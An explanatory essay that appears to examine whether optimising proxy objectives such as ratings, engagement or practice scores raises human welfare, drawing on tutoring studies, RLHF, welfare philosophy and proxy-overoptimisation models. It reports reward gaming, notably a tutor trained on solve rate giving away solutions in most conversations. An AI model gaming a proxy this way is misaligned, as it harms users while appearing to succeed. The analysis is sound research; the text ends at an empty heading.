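# Testing the assumption that a proxy objective tracks human welfare

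## What a bridge assumption claims

Developers train an AI system to raise some number, such as a rating, a test score, or the minutes people spend with it, and they use such numbers to choose between finished systems. Anyone who then calls the system good for its users is also claiming, usually without saying so, that raising the number makes those users' lives go better. A bridge assumption is this claim, made for a particular kind of use.

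Suppose a company tunes a tutoring assistant to raise students' scores on practice problems. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) tested a similar setup with a simulated student. A small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B, was the tutor, and a second language model played the student. The two discussed a maths problem for up to 16 turns, the student then attempted the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts became the tutor's reward. When the tutor was trained on that reward alone, a conversation with it raised the student's solve rate by 36.2 percentage points, compared with 11.3 points before training. But the trained tutor also gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3%.

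Such a tutor would be good for real students only if several conditions held, and a practice score doesn't measure most of them. The higher scores would have to come from a skill the student has gained and can still use next month, on a different problem, without the tutor. The skill would have to matter to the student. And the hours with the tutor would have to do no more harm than good, for instance by not weakening the student's habit of trying before asking for help.

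Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also trained tutors on a fuller reward:

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ

Here r_sol is the share of correct attempts, r_ped is 1 if every AI judge on a panel accepts the conversation as good teaching and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty for a rejected conversation. With λ at 0.75, the gain in solve rate fell to 25.3 points and the leaks fell to 10.6%. The result may well be a better tutor, but the evidence comes from a simulated student and AI judges, and the team say that measuring whether someone has truly learned a topic takes a delayed test.

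The choice of measure matters just as much to someone choosing an existing tutor rather than training one. Among the models in the same experiment, DeepSeek V3 had the largest gain in solve rate (39.3 points) but leaked the solution in 46.6% of conversations. Google's LearnLM 2.0, a model specialised for teaching, had the second-smallest gain (4.3 points), but it leaked in under 1% of conversations and scored highest for teaching quality. Schools would therefore buy different products depending on which of the two measures they used, and they couldn't tell from these figures which product their pupils would learn more from.

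### The terms

The *proxy objective*, or proxy, is the measurable quantity that developers train, select or tune a system to increase. In the tutoring case it is the practice score. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person, and theories differ on what it consists in. Welfare cannot be measured directly, so a test of the proxy compares it with a *welfare measure*, an observable outcome chosen for the domain. For a maths tutor, this might be an exam that students take without help some weeks later. The exam is also a stand-in for welfare, but it is closer than the practice score to what the tutoring was meant to achieve.

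A *bridge assumption* is then the claim that, in a stated domain and range of use, raising the proxy raises welfare.

The word "raising" makes this a claim about what happens when someone acts on the proxy, which is stronger than saying that the two quantities tend to go together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could do large-scale harm, sets out the difference formally. Let M be the proxy and V the thing one cares about. Even if M and V correlate positively across a set of existing cases, the policy with the highest expected M may not have the highest expected V. For example, students who do well on practice problems probably do well in exams because they have studied, but a tutor that hands out answers raises their practice scores without getting them to study.

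A bridge assumption claims only that, within a stated range, more of the proxy brings more welfare. The system that scores best on the proxy need not be the best one for welfare. A tutor that moves from muddled explanations to clear ones might well raise both scores and learning. If further training moves it from clear explanations to finished answers, only the scores keep rising. The assumption has to name a range because it could hold over the first change and fail over the second. It also has to name a domain, because it could hold in one and fail in another. *proxymate* (2026), which describes a software package for checking proxies, treats whether a proxy carries over from one domain to another as a separate level of validation.

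### Three gaps

Between a trained system and the good of its users lie three gaps, and discussions of AI often run them together.

One gap is between what the system does and what its objective rewards. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the common belief that training closes this gap the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". They argue that in practice training never quite closes it, because a finite network can represent only some functions, it learns from a finite sample of the world, and the search for good settings stops before it reaches the best ones. They mention an image classifier that learns to associate insects with foliage and then fails on insects in front of an unusual background. The objective of recognising insects was fine, but the system did not meet it on pictures unlike its training pictures.

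A system can also meet its objective and miss what the developer meant, as the leaking tutor did. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers use for learning. Their main example is a self-driving car. Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so developers train the car to imitate human drivers. One model, A, may predict ordinary driving on wide roads a little better than another, B, but respond worse to rare hazards. Because the hazards are rare, they hardly affect the average, so A gets the better imitation score even though it is far worse at what the developers wanted. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that the gap can disappear when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, because a sound proof checker tests for exactly what the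 developer wants.

The remaining gap is between what the developer intends and what is good for users. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study mainly from Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) count an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours the developer to the user's detriment, for example by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals. They also count it as misaligned if it harms the user and benefits nobody, for example by slowly eroding the user's skills. A developer with good motives can still cause harm. A tutoring firm may want higher exam marks and build a tutor that delivers them, yet leave pupils worse off because earning those marks made them lose sleep or all interest in the subject. Even the proof checker leaves this gap open, because it can guarantee that a proof is valid but not that the theorem benefits anyone.

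A bridge assumption concerns the link between the objective and welfare. It therefore covers both the mistakes developers make in writing down their aim and the choice of the aim itself. It does not cover the gap between the system's behaviour and the objective. If training does not raise the proxy when real people use the system, that is an engineering failure, which is separate from the question of how a higher proxy affects people.

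A bridge assumption can also hold without anyone having good intentions. If people mostly renew subscriptions that help them, the assumption is true of renewals, and a firm that cares only about renewals may build something that helps its users. Equally, a developer's sincere concern for users is no evidence that the assumption holds.

### How ratings become a training signal

The best-known proxy for chat assistants comes from human ratings, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second neural network, the reward model, on a large collection of these picks, called preference data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes this step as training a network to predict which of two alternatives a person would choose, then inferring a reward from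 those predictions. Usually, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds. In the last stage, policy training, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the assistant towards answers that score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler alternative that trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

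The optimised quantity is therefore a prediction of what a rater would pick. The rater is usually someone other than the user, and picks after reading the answer but before anyone has acted on it. Gabriel and colleagues point out that raters' preferences may shape how a model behaves towards people quite unlike them, and that pooling the ratings can favour the majority view among raters.

Sometimes models do the rating instead of people. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) collected several candidate replies for each point in a tutoring dialogue, some from human tutors and some from language models. They scored each reply as s = λy + (1 − λ)r, where y is a model's predicted probability that the student's next answer will be correct and r is GPT-4o's mark for teaching quality. With λ at 0.5, they formed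 preference pairs from replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1, then trained a tutor on those pairs with DPO. The trained tutor reached an average predicted probability of 0.65, against 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. GPT-3.5 had played the students in these dialogues, so the "student outcome" is another model's prediction of what a simulated student would say next, not a measurement of real students.

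Scarlatos and colleagues checked the scores against human judgments. Two university students ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, and on average they, like the predictor, ranked the trained tutor first. But their individual rankings hardly agreed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06 between the two students and averaged 0.08 between them and the predictor. The team attributed this to the subjectivity of the task and to many near-ties. Whatever the cause, the check compared the predictor's predictions about future answers with human predictions, not with the answers themselves.

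Other proxies come directly from the product. Engagement counts clicks, messages or minutes. Return visits count who comes back after a week or a month. Test scores are used for students and, as benchmarks, for models. A firm that switches to the cheapest model that meets some quality standard is minimising cost per answer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a recommender system whose proxy includes engagement or revenue but omits users' well-being and the diversity of content. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) also names engagement and revenue as narrow proxies through which AI may amplify outcomes that are bad for people.

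### Why developers use proxies at all

Using a proxy is not a sign of carelessness, since effects on welfare are slow to appear and even business outcomes often arrive too late to guide a decision. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), a statistical study of online experiments, notes that outcomes such as long-term retention may take 30, 60 or 90 days to mature, while the decision to launch is due sooner. In one of its worked examples, seven of ten groups of users have enrolled by a review in the third week, but final outcomes are available for only two. Finding out whether a tutor helped someone get through the next year of mathematics would take longer still.

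The next obstacle is the number of pupils needed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues drew on 10,000 problems to train their tutor and ran eight complete conversations for each problem they used. There are not enough pupils who would sit through that many conversations with a half-trained tutor and then come back weeks later for an exam. Scarlatos and colleagues say they could not get access to students on the scale they needed.

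*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) coded 88 studies of tutors that run on large language models. Of these, 77 evaluated teaching quality in some form, but only 34 reported any downstream outcome for the learner or the task. Adak and colleagues describe a trade-off behind these numbers. Rewards given at every turn of a conversation are easy for a model to learn from but also easy to game. Delayed outcomes are closer to student learning, but they are noisy, and in training they tend to depend on simulated students.

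People also disagree about what to measure. Gabriel and colleagues observe that on many accounts of well-being a good life involves several things, such as health, education and happiness, and that these can conflict within one person, as when someone's wishes are at odds with their long-term health. Even a team with unlimited time and money would have to decide what to count. A practice score or a thumbs-up is appealing partly because it avoids that disagreement.

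### The word "bridge"

A bridge assumption is a claim that lets us draw a conclusion about something that matters from something we measured. Philosophers of science have long used a similar phrase. Carl Hempel used "bridge principles" for statements that connect the unobservable terms of a theory with things we can observe. The two ideas are close, but this does not show that writers on AI took the word from philosophy of science.

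"Bridge assumption" is not yet a settled term for the link between a proxy and welfare, and it already has another use. Liu's 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, uses it for whatever links the situations an evaluator can test to those a system meets after release. That assumption connects one set of behaviour to another, so it would hold for a system that behaved in deployment exactly as it did in testing, even if the system did its users no good.

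*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) describes a closer concept, the "outcome assumption", which is about whether a benchmark's criterion tracks real-world outcomes. It separates these from "task assumptions", which are about whether the benchmark faithfully represents the conditions of use. An outcome assumption is a bridge assumption whenever the outcome is a patient's welfare. In the wider literature on proxies, the outcome is often something else. The targets in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* are retention, revenue and customer lifetime value, so a proxy that passes its tests has been shown to predict business outcomes, but the tests don't measure how the customers are doing.

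## Which part is empirical and which part is a value judgement

To find out how a product's customers are doing, someone first has to decide what doing well means. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) starts from the three families of answers that philosophers have given. According to mental-state theories, people are well off to the extent that they have certain experiences. Hedonism, the best known of these theories, counts pleasure and pain. According to desire theories, usually called preference satisfaction theories in economics, people are well off to the extent that they get what they want, whether or not getting it makes them feel satisfied. According to objective-list theories, some goods, such as health, education and friendship, make life better even for people who neither want nor enjoy them.

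The same proxy can track welfare under one of these theories but not under another. Suppose a company changes the ranking rule of its video feed, and the proxy, minutes watched, rises from 40 to 60 each evening for a user called Mara. She enjoys the extra clips, but every morning she regrets them and says she would rather have slept, and every evening she watches them again. Suppose too that her pleasure is greater than the discomfort of the regret and tiredness.

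| Conception of welfare | What counts about the extra 20 minutes | Is Mara better off? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | The pleasure outweighs the discomfort | Yes |
| Desire theory, counting the wants she acts on | She chose to keep watching | Yes |
| Desire theory, counting the wants she has on reflection | She would rather have slept | No |
| Objective list that includes health but not amusement | She lost sleep | No |

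The four rows describe the same woman on the same evenings. Following her for another year might show whether the pleasure outweighs the tiredness, but it wouldn't show which row to use.

Whether an event is good for someone can depend on the period over which well-being is counted, as well as on the theory of well-being. *How Group Lives Go Well* (Beverley and Hurley, 2025) discusses a common way to value an event for a person, by comparing her well-being with what it would have been without the event. In one example, Jill runs up a hill for exercise. If well-being is pleasure and only the minutes of the run count, the run is bad for her because it hurts, but if later years count too, it may be good for her because it prevents later pain. Similarly, a tutor that makes pupils struggle with a problem before it helps them could look bad over a short period and good over a longer one.

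### The claim in conditional form

A bridge assumption contains both a value judgement and a factual claim, and the argument for separating them is short:

1. What welfare consists in is a normative question, a question about what is good for a person.
2. Once someone has fixed an answer, whether raising the proxy brings about more of that good is a question about the world.
3. So a bridge assumption is an empirical claim, conditional on a stated conception of welfare.

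The full claim has the form "if welfare consists in C, then in domain D and range R, raising the proxy raises welfare". Two people who disagree about C can still agree on the result of a test, even if only one of them thinks the result matters.

A developer might doubt the opening premise and hope that enough data will eventually reveal what welfare is. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, considers this hope in its most ambitious form, which is that brain measurements could show what is good for people. Zhu compares an intervention p with the status quo p₀ by

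Δ(p, p₀; U) = W(p; U) − W(p₀; U)

Here U is the utility that the evaluator chooses to count as welfare, and W is a person's expected total of U over time, with later amounts discounted. Data can show how people behave under p and what happens to them, but the evaluator has to supply U. Zhu concludes that no measurement determines it. The paper is conceptual and nobody has yet applied its checklist to a body of published work, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on experiments.

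Zhu also uses a model of self-control that fits Mara well. Her choices follow a weighted mix of long-run utility u^L and short-run utility u^S, λu^L + (1 − λ)u^S, and the weight λ falls when temptation is near. If the extra 20 minutes are worth −3 in the long run and +2 in the short run (made-up values), and stopping is worth 0, the mix is 2 − 5λ, so Mara keeps watching whenever λ is below 0.4. If λ is 0.2 in bed at eleven and 0.7 at breakfast, she will choose the clips at night and regret them in the morning. An evaluator who sets U equal to u^S scores the new ranking rule at +2 an evening, and one who sets U equal to u^L scores it at −3.

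A dispute that seems to be about values can turn out to be partly factual. On one account of smoking, cues such as the sight of a cigarette lead smokers to act against their own long-run interests. On another, called rational addiction, smokers are following a consistent plan and making no mistake. Zhu notes that both accounts predict the same uptake of smoking and the same stated wish to quit, but that brain data could in principle tell them apart. Similar evidence might show whether Mara's evenings are lapses by her own standards. A strict hedonist could agree that they are and still argue that the pleasure was real.

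The British government's appraisal of the Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which Zhu works through, contains both value judgements and an empirical claim. The government made value judgements when it chose to count health, valued each quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by how healthy it is) at £70,000, and discounted future health gains at 1.5% a year. Its projection that the law would avoid 154,800 deaths in England by 2100 is an empirical claim that could prove wrong. Someone who cares more than the government does about the freedom to smoke could accept the projection and still oppose the law.

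The conditional form can be abused. A video company could define welfare as minutes watched, and its proxy would then pass by definition. The claim would be empty, because nobody would defend minutes watched as an account of how well a life goes. Economists make a much more respectable version of the same move.

### Preferences as welfare and as evidence of welfare

Standard welfare economics identifies welfare with the satisfaction of stable, coherent preferences, which people reveal by choosing. If that is right, and if clicks and ratings reveal those preferences, then a system that people choose more often is better for them by definition, and there is nothing to test. Fumagalli notes that some economists go further and use "welfare" only as a technical label for a person's ranking of the options. A firm can adopt that usage, but it can't then claim that its product makes lives go better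 in the ordinary sense.

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) reject the definition of welfare as preference satisfaction. People often prefer something for other people's sake, and even when they think only of themselves, they may prefer what is worse for them because of a false belief. In these cases, getting what they prefer doesn't make them better off. Hausman and McPherson still accept preferences as reliable evidence of what is good for people, provided those people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what serves them.

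Hausman later developed this account, and Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists its three conditions. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent at evaluating what is good for them, and choose with their own good in mind. Hersch imagines a woman who is offered a drink full of arsenic. If she knows what is in it and wants to live, her refusal is good evidence that drinking it would be bad for her. But she might drink it because she has never heard of arsenic, or because dying is the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisonous. Her choice would not be evidence that the drink is good for her in either case.

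Several proxies in AI meet these conditions poorly. A rater who picks the better of two answers to a stranger's medical question isn't choosing for her own good. Mara chooses for herself and knows her options, but the next morning she says she chose badly. Someone who renews a subscription after a year of use probably comes closer to meeting them. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, accepts that where preferences are poor evidence of welfare, policymakers have little reason to satisfy them.

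Preference theories still have defenders. Fumagalli distinguishes among people's actual preferences, the informed preferences they can form with accurate information and careful thought, and the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He says that most philosophers and welfare economists seriously doubt the theory based on actual preferences, and he defends the one based on informed preferences. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, denies that satisfying even informed and rational preferences constitutes well-being.

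Researchers can test a proxy before this dispute is settled. Clicks, for example, record what people actually choose. If welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, whether more clicks mean more welfare is an empirical question, which researchers can answer by finding out what users want once they are well informed. The bridge assumption is true by definition only if welfare consists in satisfying actual preferences and the proxy records each user's own preferences without error. A reward model fails the second condition because it predicts what other people would pick.

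*Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) argues that those who treat preferences as evidence of welfare still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least better than any other evidence. Hersch adds that judging whether a person is competent to evaluate her own good requires a standard of what is good for her, and a policy-maker who stays neutral between theories of welfare has none. Hausman answers by relying on platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it. Hersch replies that where a platitude applies directly, nobody needs to study choices. In harder cases, platitudes can support using choices, life-satisfaction surveys or health statistics as evidence, and these may point to different policies. This is a good reason to give up neutrality and state which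 conception of welfare a test assumes.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, carry the dispute over to AI. They call the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist", because it models people as maximising the satisfaction of their preferences and counts an AI system as aligned when it maximises the same thing for them. One of their targets is the usual model of human choice, in which the probability that a person chooses option c is

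P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. With two options and β set to 1, this becomes the formula that developers use to fit reward models to raters' picks. If Mara keeps watching on nine evenings out of ten, the formula implies that watching is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more units of utility to her than stopping. It treats the tenth evening as noise and leaves no room for the possibility that the other nine were the mistakes.

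Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that real errors are often systematic. For example, people respond to how a choice is framed, and they misjudge high and low probabilities. A modeller could try to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but behaviour alone may not separate the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even favouring simpler models does not rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are minimising the satisfaction of their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and between contexts. Mara wants one thing at night and another in the morning, so a developer trying to satisfy "her preferences" would have to decide which ones.

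Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and to have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. They cover a lot of ground quickly and don't claim a decisive argument for any one thesis. Their proposal isn't a test of welfare, since an assistant could meet an agreed standard of honesty and still do little for its user's life. Their criticisms explain how a proxy built on choices could miss welfare, but not how often it does.

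In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave survey respondents pairs of hypothetical situations and asked which they would choose and which would give them higher subjective well-being. One pair consisted of a job paying $80,000 with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 at unusual hours. Respondents usually chose the option they predicted would give them higher well-being, but there were systematic reversals. Other predictions, including those about sense of purpose, control over life, family happiness and social status, helped explain choices even after the researchers allowed for subjective well-being.

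The reversals mean different things under different theories of welfare. A hedonist can say that choices are imperfect evidence of welfare because people sometimes choose a less happy life. A desire theorist can say that a happiness score misses part of welfare, since people want purpose and a happy family as well as their own happiness. *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, a UCLA Anderson Review article on this line of research, raises the possibility that scientists have misread what people want.

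Both answers in the survey were also predictions about imagined situations, so the study didn't compare choices with how people later felt. The results give some support to treating considered choices as evidence of welfare, but much less to treating clicks that way, because most people think harder about choosing a job than about choosing the next video.

### Whether anyone can observe welfare

Claims about welfare may be testable even though nobody can observe welfare, since an objection on that ground would also have ruled out thermometers. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) draw on recent philosophy of measurement, according to which scientists develop a concept such as temperature together with the procedure for detecting it, and keep correcting each against the other. They find a similar logic in how psychologists check a questionnaire's construct validity,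 the degree to which it captures the concept behind it. A plausible theory of the concept should inform the questions, the pattern of answers should suggest that people are responding to that concept, and the scores should vary with other things roughly as existing knowledge would predict.

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, on which people make five judgements about their lives, went through this process in 1985. A single underlying factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the answers. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores correlated at r = 0.43 with ratings from a long interview about how active they remained and how far they directed their own learning. Alexandrova and Haybron call that adequate by the standards of the discipline. The match is loose, since the two measures share about 18% of their variance. Still, the scale could have failed these checks, and that possibility would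 make no sense if welfare left no observable traces.

Alexandrova and Haybron are much less happy with how researchers apply the method. Nearly everything in well-being research correlates with nearly everything else, so two very different measures can both show plausible correlations. People's judgements of their lives track material prosperity more closely, while their reported feelings track whether they had friends to count on, learned something new, or were treated with respect the day before. Some researchers prefer life judgements because they respond more to income and good government. But if hedonism is true, the right conclusion may be that well-being doesn't depend very much on either. Researchers can't use statistics to decide which measure is better without a view of what welfare is.

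Alexandrova and Haybron's other example is the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, a popular 20-item mood questionnaire. It has items for feeling alert, attentive and excited, but none for joy, tranquillity, anxiety or stress. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and used statistics to cut it to a set that gave nearly the same results as a longer list would. A feed that kept its users alert and excited might do well on such a scale even if it took away their peace of mind. Alexandrova and Haybron therefore want researchers to also check "normative validity", which is whether a measure captures what is important about the thing it measures. They say it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being makes what it measures important.

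The task is easier when the question is narrower. Alexandrova has drawn attention to measures for people in particular circumstances, and Hersch cites her on indicators for people with osteoporosis and fractured vertebrae, children in armed conflict, and victims of school bullying. We can see that pain and the ability to get dressed matter to someone with a fractured spine without having a complete theory of the good life. The Brains Blog's *Is Well-being a Number?*, a post about Alexandrova's book on the science of well-being, calls for more theorising at this level, between a grand theory and a questionnaire. The post concludes that, with this approach, the science can be "value-laden, objective, and empirical at once".

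Because the claim is conditional, it already allows that no finding about the world could tell us what welfare is. Testing it requires a stated conception of welfare whose ingredients people can detect, at least roughly. Most of the candidates meet this requirement, but a few may not. Beverley and Hurley describe an activist whose cause succeeds only after her death. On some desire theories, her life went better as a result, but no follow-up survey could have detected this.

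### Whose welfare

A claim that a proxy "raises welfare" also has to specify whose welfare. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes account of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. The model does what Mark wants but harms society. Its users might each enjoy the feed and be slightly better off, while the polarisation harms people who have never opened it. The bridge assumption would then hold for users but could fail for the public.

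Proxies built on choices can also mix up different people's welfare. Hersch mentions a mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger. Her choice is evidence of what is good for the stranger. Similarly, a woman who gives an assistant the highest rating for help with her father's care may be recording a benefit to him, even if the evening's work left her exhausted.

Adding up gains and losses across people requires another value judgement. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, argues that AI systems almost always create winners and losers, because each maximises a single measurable objective in a society where people have different ones. To judge a system, someone has to assess the individual gains and losses and state openly how to weigh them. Suppose a new chat assistant makes 900 users better off by 1 unit each and 100 users worse off by 5 units each. The total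 is +400 and the average is +0.4, so the change passes a test of average welfare even though one user in ten is much worse off. If losses count double, perhaps because those users were already struggling, the total becomes −100 and the change fails. The number of people who lose and the size of their losses are empirical questions, but whether to count those losses double is a value judgement.

A reward model trained on everyone's pooled ratings also trades people off against one another, usually without anyone having chosen the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that such aggregates may not track aggregate welfare. Korinek and Balwit think a full social ranking of outcomes is unattainable in practice and settle for a partial one, which leaves some comparisons open. A change that helps some people and harms nobody counts as an improvement however much weight each person gets. But checking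 that it harms nobody requires data from outside the firm's own records, which omit people who never use the product.

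## Why a proxy can fail once it is optimised

Even if a firm collected that wider data and found that people with higher proxy scores were better off, the correlation might not hold once the firm trained a system to raise the proxy.

The mildest problem with a proxy is random error. Suppose the proxy equals the thing we care about plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Picking the highest scores then partly selects for lucky errors. If the error varies as much as the true value does, only half of any lead in the proxy is real, so a tutor that scores 10 points above the mean is on average 5 points better than the mean. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out this calculation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that the true value still rises whenever the proxy does. The true gain is smaller than the gain in the proxy, but the bridge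 assumption holds. For welfare to fall while the proxy rises, the error must be worse than independent, normal noise, or there must be a cause other than noise.

### A model of what the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models one way a proxy can fail once it is optimised. The model represents a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. True utility rises with every feature. The proxy rises with the features it includes and doesn't depend on the others. Resources are limited, increasing any feature uses more of them, and each feature has a lower bound.

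In the earlier recommender example, a content feed has four features: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, and the limit is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality, so the proxy is A + B. Suppose, using made-up values, that the lower bounds are 0 and the feed starts at (2, 2, 6, 6). Utility starts at 16 and the proxy at 4. Optimisation might first take the feed to (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is only 10 there, so optimisation continues to about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The proxy and utility are then both about 14.1, so utility is lower than at the start even though the proxy has risen.

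The utility in this example is the designer's, so it includes revenue. The mathematics is the same if utility stands for users' welfare.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound. If an omitted feature were above its lower bound, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, and spending those resources on an included feature would raise the proxy. So the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

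The proof assumes that the proxy and the cost are continuous functions, so that small trades are possible, and that increasing any feature raises the cost. The second assumption can fail in practice. If pupils who sleep well also score better, cutting their sleep doesn't free anything that could raise their scores, and training a tutor on scores might even protect some of their sleep. The theorem applies to goods that compete with the proxy for time, attention or money.

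### Neth's example

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses an example with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y. Neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state divides the resources evenly, so 2^x = 2^y = 10. Then x and y are both log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and utility is about 6.64.

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising x means reducing y to 0. Since 2^0 = 1, this leaves 2^x = 19, so x is log₂ 19, or about 4.25. Utility is also about 4.25, because y adds nothing to it.

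Whether this counts as harm depends on where the world starts. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2).

The model doesn't fix the route between start and finish. On one simple route from (3, 3), the optimiser first uses up the spare resources and takes from y only when it has to:

| x (the proxy) | y | Resources used | True utility |
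|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

At first, utility rises with the proxy. By the time x reaches 4, the gain is gone, and the last quarter of a unit of x lowers utility by 1.75 units. The same approach from (2, 2) passes through (4, 2), where utility is 6, before ending at 4.25. Optimisation can lose most of the utility it gained along the way even when it leaves the world better than it was.

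Suppose a researcher surveys three towns at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) before any optimisation. Across these towns x correlates perfectly with utility, because towns that make fuller use of their resources have more of both features. Optimising x leads towns to give up y to get more x, but no town in the survey has done this, so the survey can't show how that trade would affect utility.

Neth adds that the theorem about unmentioned features holds even if true utility doesn't rise with the features in the proxy, so it also covers a proxy that has no value in itself and is only correlated with something valuable. If only x matters, but a developer maximises y because the two have always moved together, optimisation pushes x to its lower bound.

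### When the damage is certain

Taking y to 0 was harmful from one starting point and slightly helpful from the other, so we need a further condition before we can conclude that optimising a proxy is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose one that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that reach that level within the resource limit is closed and bounded, even when the lower bounds are ignored. Moving far enough in any direction therefore either breaks the resource limit or takes utility below that level.

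An example where the condition fails shows why it matters. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. At the limit, each extra unit of y replaces one unit of x but adds twice as much utility, so replacing x with y always increases true utility. The state with the highest proxy value is therefore also the best state.

If Compactness holds, optimising an incomplete proxy will take utility below any given level, provided that a feature the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound. In Neth's main example, reducing the lower bound of y from 0 to −10 would let x rise by only another 0.07, but utility at the proxy's maximum would be about −5.7.

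Neth thinks Compactness is too weak, because real lower bounds may not be low enough for the damage to occur. The world that starts at (2, 2) satisfies Compactness and still ends up better off. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If utility can't fall below 0, the set of states worth at least 0 includes every feasible state, and it is unbounded because features can keep falling. Optimisation can still do damage when utility has such a limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps utility between 0 and 1 and ranks the states as before. Compactness now fails, but maximising x still takes the world from (3, 3) to a worse state.

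Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then never leads to the best state. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the world worse than it started. In the example, the best feasible state with y at 0 is worth 4.25, so the world satisfies Actual Balance if it starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but not if it starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

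Neither condition requires precise units of utility. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Actual Balance requires an ordering of states from worse to better, but the ordering can leave some pairs unranked, so the condition suits people who think some social outcomes can't be compared, as Korinek and Balwit do.

Whether Actual Balance holds in a given domain depends partly on facts and partly on values. For a video feed, it might mean that users get some sleep now, and that no supply of clips could make up for getting the least sleep possible. That is easy to accept, but Actual Balance is harder to judge when the neglected feature is something nobody has thought of measuring.

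Both results also describe the state that optimisation eventually approaches but not how fast it gets there, so a developer can't use them to predict whether utility will start to fall after a week of training or never within the product's lifetime. Neth leaves out other causes of change that could keep a feature from ever reaching its lower bound. For example, people have to get up for work, which limits how much sleep they can lose to a feed.

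### Proxies that are almost right

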